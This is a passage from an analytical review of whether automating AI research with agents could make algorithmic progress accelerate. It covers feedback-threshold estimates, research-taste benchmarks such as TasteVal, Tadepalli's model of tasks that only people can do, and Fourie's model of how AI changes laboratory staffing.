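Better algorithms might get a lab around the ceiling if they reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for agents. The lab could then increase both together on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments excludes this, because the same algorithms also make the lab's largest model more advanced, and an experiment close to that model in size takes as much compute as before. Better algorithms therefore get a lab around the ceiling only if experiments well below the frontier are still informative.

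### The feedback threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback without choosing a formula for labor and compute. They ask how much one round of improvement speeds up the next. Progress accelerates without any added people or chips if

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The model sets the return to research at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 (the constant *e*) adds roughly 6.5 points. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

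To see why, suppose the lab triples its algorithmic efficiency, which raises its next model by about seven points. If each point raises research effort by 15.4%, compounded continuously, research effort also triples. With a return to research of 1, this is just enough for the next tripling of efficiency to take no longer than the last.

The estimate of what AI has actually delivered is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues then took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview as an upper estimate of the change:

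ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

At this rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort only 1.9-fold, so the next tripling would take longer.

The fourfold figure covers only people's work, while total research effort also depends on compute. In Greenblatt's formula, labor has an exponent of 0.55, so a 9% gain in labor adds only about 5% to the pace of research. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, during which agents became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight of the 16 points, the rate would have been 17%, above the threshold.

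The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth counting every stage of training. If research inputs still only tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Inputs have also grown faster recently, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

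The calculation also leaves out several effects:

- Better models earn money, which buys more chips. This ordinary business feedback could sustain acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not.
- Many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. A lab that stopped enlarging its runs might get less from each discovery.
- Agents may improve only some parts of training. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and agents make one of them a hundred times cheaper, total cost falls by only 49.5%.
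- Agents may become better at research with quick tests without becoming much better at other work, so an acceleration in algorithms need not spread to the rest of the economy.

Some evidence suggests that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents worked on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people's returns fell much more slowly.

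In a research note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore more useful for identifying what labs should measure than for predicting whether progress will accelerate.

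### Better choice of experiments

A lab with a fixed number of chips can progress faster if it wastes less of their time. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested research agents on nine tasks with a simulated chip. The agents needed 52% of the chip's time for their results, used 22% for unnecessary work, and left the chip idle for the other 26%. The test used tasks on which agents persistently wasted time, so the figures don't describe a typical lab. Eliminating such waste would be a one-time gain.

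Choosing better experiments could help for longer. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), a separate model chose which of an agent's ideas to run. The best such system took about 15 hours to reach the results that an unguided agent reached in 24.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct measurement of this skill. It has eight research tasks, such as choosing text to train a small language model. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets at most 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

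One measure of a model's skill is how much computing time it saves. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

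This kind of research taste raises the ceiling. In the example with equal weights and a σ of 0.5, a lab with fifty times the labor has a research effort of 1.96. Doubling its labor raises this only to 1.98. Choosing experiments twice as well instead has the same effect as doubling its compute, and raises effort to 3.85.

Jaffe and Sherburn add this gain to Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the capabilities index, or 15.1% per point. If *a* is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers and *e* is the share that goes to experiments that AI directs, the condition becomes

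*a* × *g* + *e* × 0.151 > 0.154

where *g* is how much more research each unit of computing power yields when the AI researchers gain one point. Cunningham and colleagues put *g* between 0.15 and 0.3. Suppose it is 0.25. A fully automated lab that splits its spending equally between AI researchers and experiments gets 0.20, which is above the threshold. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers and the other two uses get a third each, the total is 0.13 and the acceleration fades.

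The result for the fully automated lab assumes that the two gains are separate. They may overlap, since choosing good experiments is part of what makes a researcher productive. The result also assumes that taste will keep improving at the recent rate, and as fast in a frontier lab as on these tasks.

The tasks are easier than a frontier lab's work in that scoring is quick and reliable, one chip is enough, and the problem is already chosen. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months, much more slowly than their multipliers, with no sign of acceleration.

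Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to label the novelty of 540 of the AI researchers' chosen solutions and found none with a truly new component. None of the human experts' solutions had one either, so the result may reflect the tasks more than any difference between people and models.

Taste has a large effect on some forecasts. In a model by the AI Futures Project, better taste alone can make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. This happened in 51% of simulations when taste doubled about every eight points on the index. When taste doubled every 4.6 points instead, the share rose to 88% and the median arrival of superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn describe these figures as naive extrapolations, and the recent trend behind them covers less than a year.

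### Tasks that only people can do

Human judgment can limit a lab in the same way as compute. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest, because research tasks partly depend on one another. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the most research the lab can produce, even with unlimited agents, is

*L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here *L* is the number of human researchers and σ measures how easily more work on one task can replace work on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If σ is zero, the ceiling is ten times the output of the human staff alone, because people can put ten times as much effort into each remaining task. If σ is 0.61, a value Tadepalli takes from an economic model of automation, plentiful AI work can partly replace scarce human work, and the ceiling rises to about 370 times that output.

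The lab also needs enough agents to approach this ceiling. If its chips could run only as many agents as it had people, automation could at most double its total research labor. Making the agents able to do more tasks would spread the same computing power over more tasks without raising that limit.

A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires AI to take over human-only tasks quickly enough to keep raising the ceiling, and to become more efficient quickly enough to supply the agents. Under Tadepalli's condition, each doubling of cumulative research must at least double both the ceiling and the supply of AI labor. The central estimates are that each doubling raises the ceiling 11-fold, far more than required, and AI labor 2.1-fold, barely enough.

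The 11-fold figure depends on an indirect measurement. METR tracks how long humans take to do the tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, and this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines the trend with the range of task lengths in METR's tests and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. This assumes that longer tasks are harder to automate and that METR's 96 tasks have a similar spread of lengths to a lab's work. The first assumption may not hold, because deciding which project to start may take a researcher only an afternoon and still be one of the last tasks that AI can do well.

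Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but its efficiency improved too slowly. The 49% is a share of assumed combinations, not a probability that AI progress will accelerate in this way. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

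The model doesn't include experiment compute, so the 49% would be too high if near-frontier experiments are a serious bottleneck. It also counts better-than-human taste only as an efficiency gain, which could make the figure too low.

Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation appears more pessimistic about human involvement, since progress usually doesn't accelerate in it if a third of research spending still goes to people. The results differ mainly because Jaffe and Sherburn ask whether progress would accelerate with a given human share, whereas in Tadepalli's model that share keeps shrinking. A lab could fall short of the threshold today and cross it later as people hand over more tasks. But if people permanently kept some important decisions, whether by law or by choice, the ceiling would stop rising.

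### Laboratory size and human employment

As AI takes over tasks, a laboratory's human staff can grow for a long time before it shrinks. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) studies academic laboratories using a model much like Lucas's theory of managerial talent. In the model, one leader supplies judgment, which AI does not increase, and other people and AI carry out the work. When AI gets cheaper, the laboratory takes on more work, which creates more of the tasks that still need people, even as AI does a growing share of the work.

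Let *s* be the share of tasks that AI does and *r* the cost of an AI task as a fraction of the cost of a human one. The amount of work the laboratory takes on is proportional to

[1 − (1 − *r*)*s*]^(−1/(1−*v*))

where *v*, as in Lucas's theory, is below 1 because the leader's attention gets stretched. Human staff, apart from the leader, is this amount multiplied by 1 − *s*. The table uses Fourie's benchmark values, an *r* of 0.1 and a *v* of 0.6, and sets everything to 1 before automation.

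| Share of tasks done by AI | Amount of work | Research output | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 24 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 93 | 15 | 6.5 |
| 98% | 209 | 25 | 4.2 |
| 100% | 316 | 32 | 0 |

Staff numbers peak when AI does about 93% of the tasks, then fall until only the leader remains at full automation. Output keeps rising throughout, so the number of employees becomes a misleading measure of how much research the laboratory does. But output rises by much less than the amount of work, because the leader has to direct 316 times as much work.

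This peak in staff numbers occurs only if nearly all tasks can eventually be automated. At the benchmark values, staff numbers rise and never fall if more than 7.4% of tasks always need a person.

Fourie looked for early signs in 36,186 preprints by 2,279 senior researchers. Through 2025, there was no detectable difference in how the number of authors per paper changed between laboratories whose work AI could more easily do and other laboratories. This is weak evidence against the model, because a survey of social scientists found that their use of coding agents began to surge only in late December 2025. Allowing for slow adoption, Fourie's median forecast for the peak is mid-2028 in fields where AI could do all the tasks. Algebra and theoretical computer science are closest to that case.

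The model also assumes that a laboratory can buy as much AI work as it wants at a constant price, which an AI developer short of chips could not do. Scarce chips would make each AI task more expensive and leave the laboratory smaller. At the benchmark value of *v*, automation would never increase the human staff if an AI task cost at least 60% as much as a human one.
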